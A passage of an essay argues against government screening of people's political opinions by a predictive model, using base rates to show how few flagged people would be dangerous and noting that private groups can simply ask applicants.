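These arguments all object to the model's mistakes. Another objection is that people are entitled to hold and express political opinions without punishment, so screening that leads to punishment is wrong even if the model makes no mistakes. A perfect test would reduce the list from 21,200 people to 2,000, but those 2,000 would still be punished for their opinions.

The strongest reply is that someone who supports a violent group may be more likely to help it, and a government that ignored this would be failing to protect people. But the opinion is only a proxy for dangerous conduct, which has its own base rate. If one supporter in a hundred would ever commit violence, there are 20 such people among the 100,000. If the 80% test recognised them as often as other supporters, it would flag about 16 of them, or one in every 1,325 people it flagged. Evidence of threats,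 weapons or money sent to the group would be far more useful, and police can look for it without sorting everyone else by opinion.

Private organisations can reply differently, because they have a freedom of association that governments lack. A political party or campaign group can reasonably want staff who share its aims, but it can ask applicants directly and does not need to infer their views from old posts.
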